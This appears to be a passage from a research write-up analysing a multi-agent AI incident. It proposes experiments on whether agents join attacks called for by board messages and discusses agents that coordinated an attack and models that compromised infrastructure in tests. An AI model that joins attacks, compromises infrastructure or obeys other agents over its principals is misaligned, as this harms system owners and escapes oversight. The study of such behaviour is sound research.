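| What the researchers change | One collective agent | Many agents that each want to pass | A goal spread by messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent learns that it has already passed | It keeps helping the others | It stops | It continues if messages tell it to |
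| Messages call for an attack that would help nobody pass | Agents ignore them | Agents ignore them | Agents join in |
| An agent can help many others by giving up a good chance of passing | It gives up its chance | It refuses | It does what the messages ask |

The test in the last row avoids the ambiguity in the real incident, where most of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. The researchers would need to check that the agents believed what they were told, and repeat the test with different AI models. To support the first explanation, they would also need to show that treating the group as a single decision-maker predicts how the whole group redistributes its work when they remove a coordinator or change which tasks are possible.

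The incident was not a clean version of that test. All the main coordinators of the attack had stopped running by early on 12 July, but a large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, apparently because something outside the group ended their runs. Activity then fell, and it is impossible to tell how much of that was due to losing the coordinators.

In a related experiment, OpenAI has since found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. A developer's instructions can therefore greatly affect how an agent behaves. Varying the messages on the board while keeping those instructions fixed would show how much agents' behavior depends on what they tell one another.
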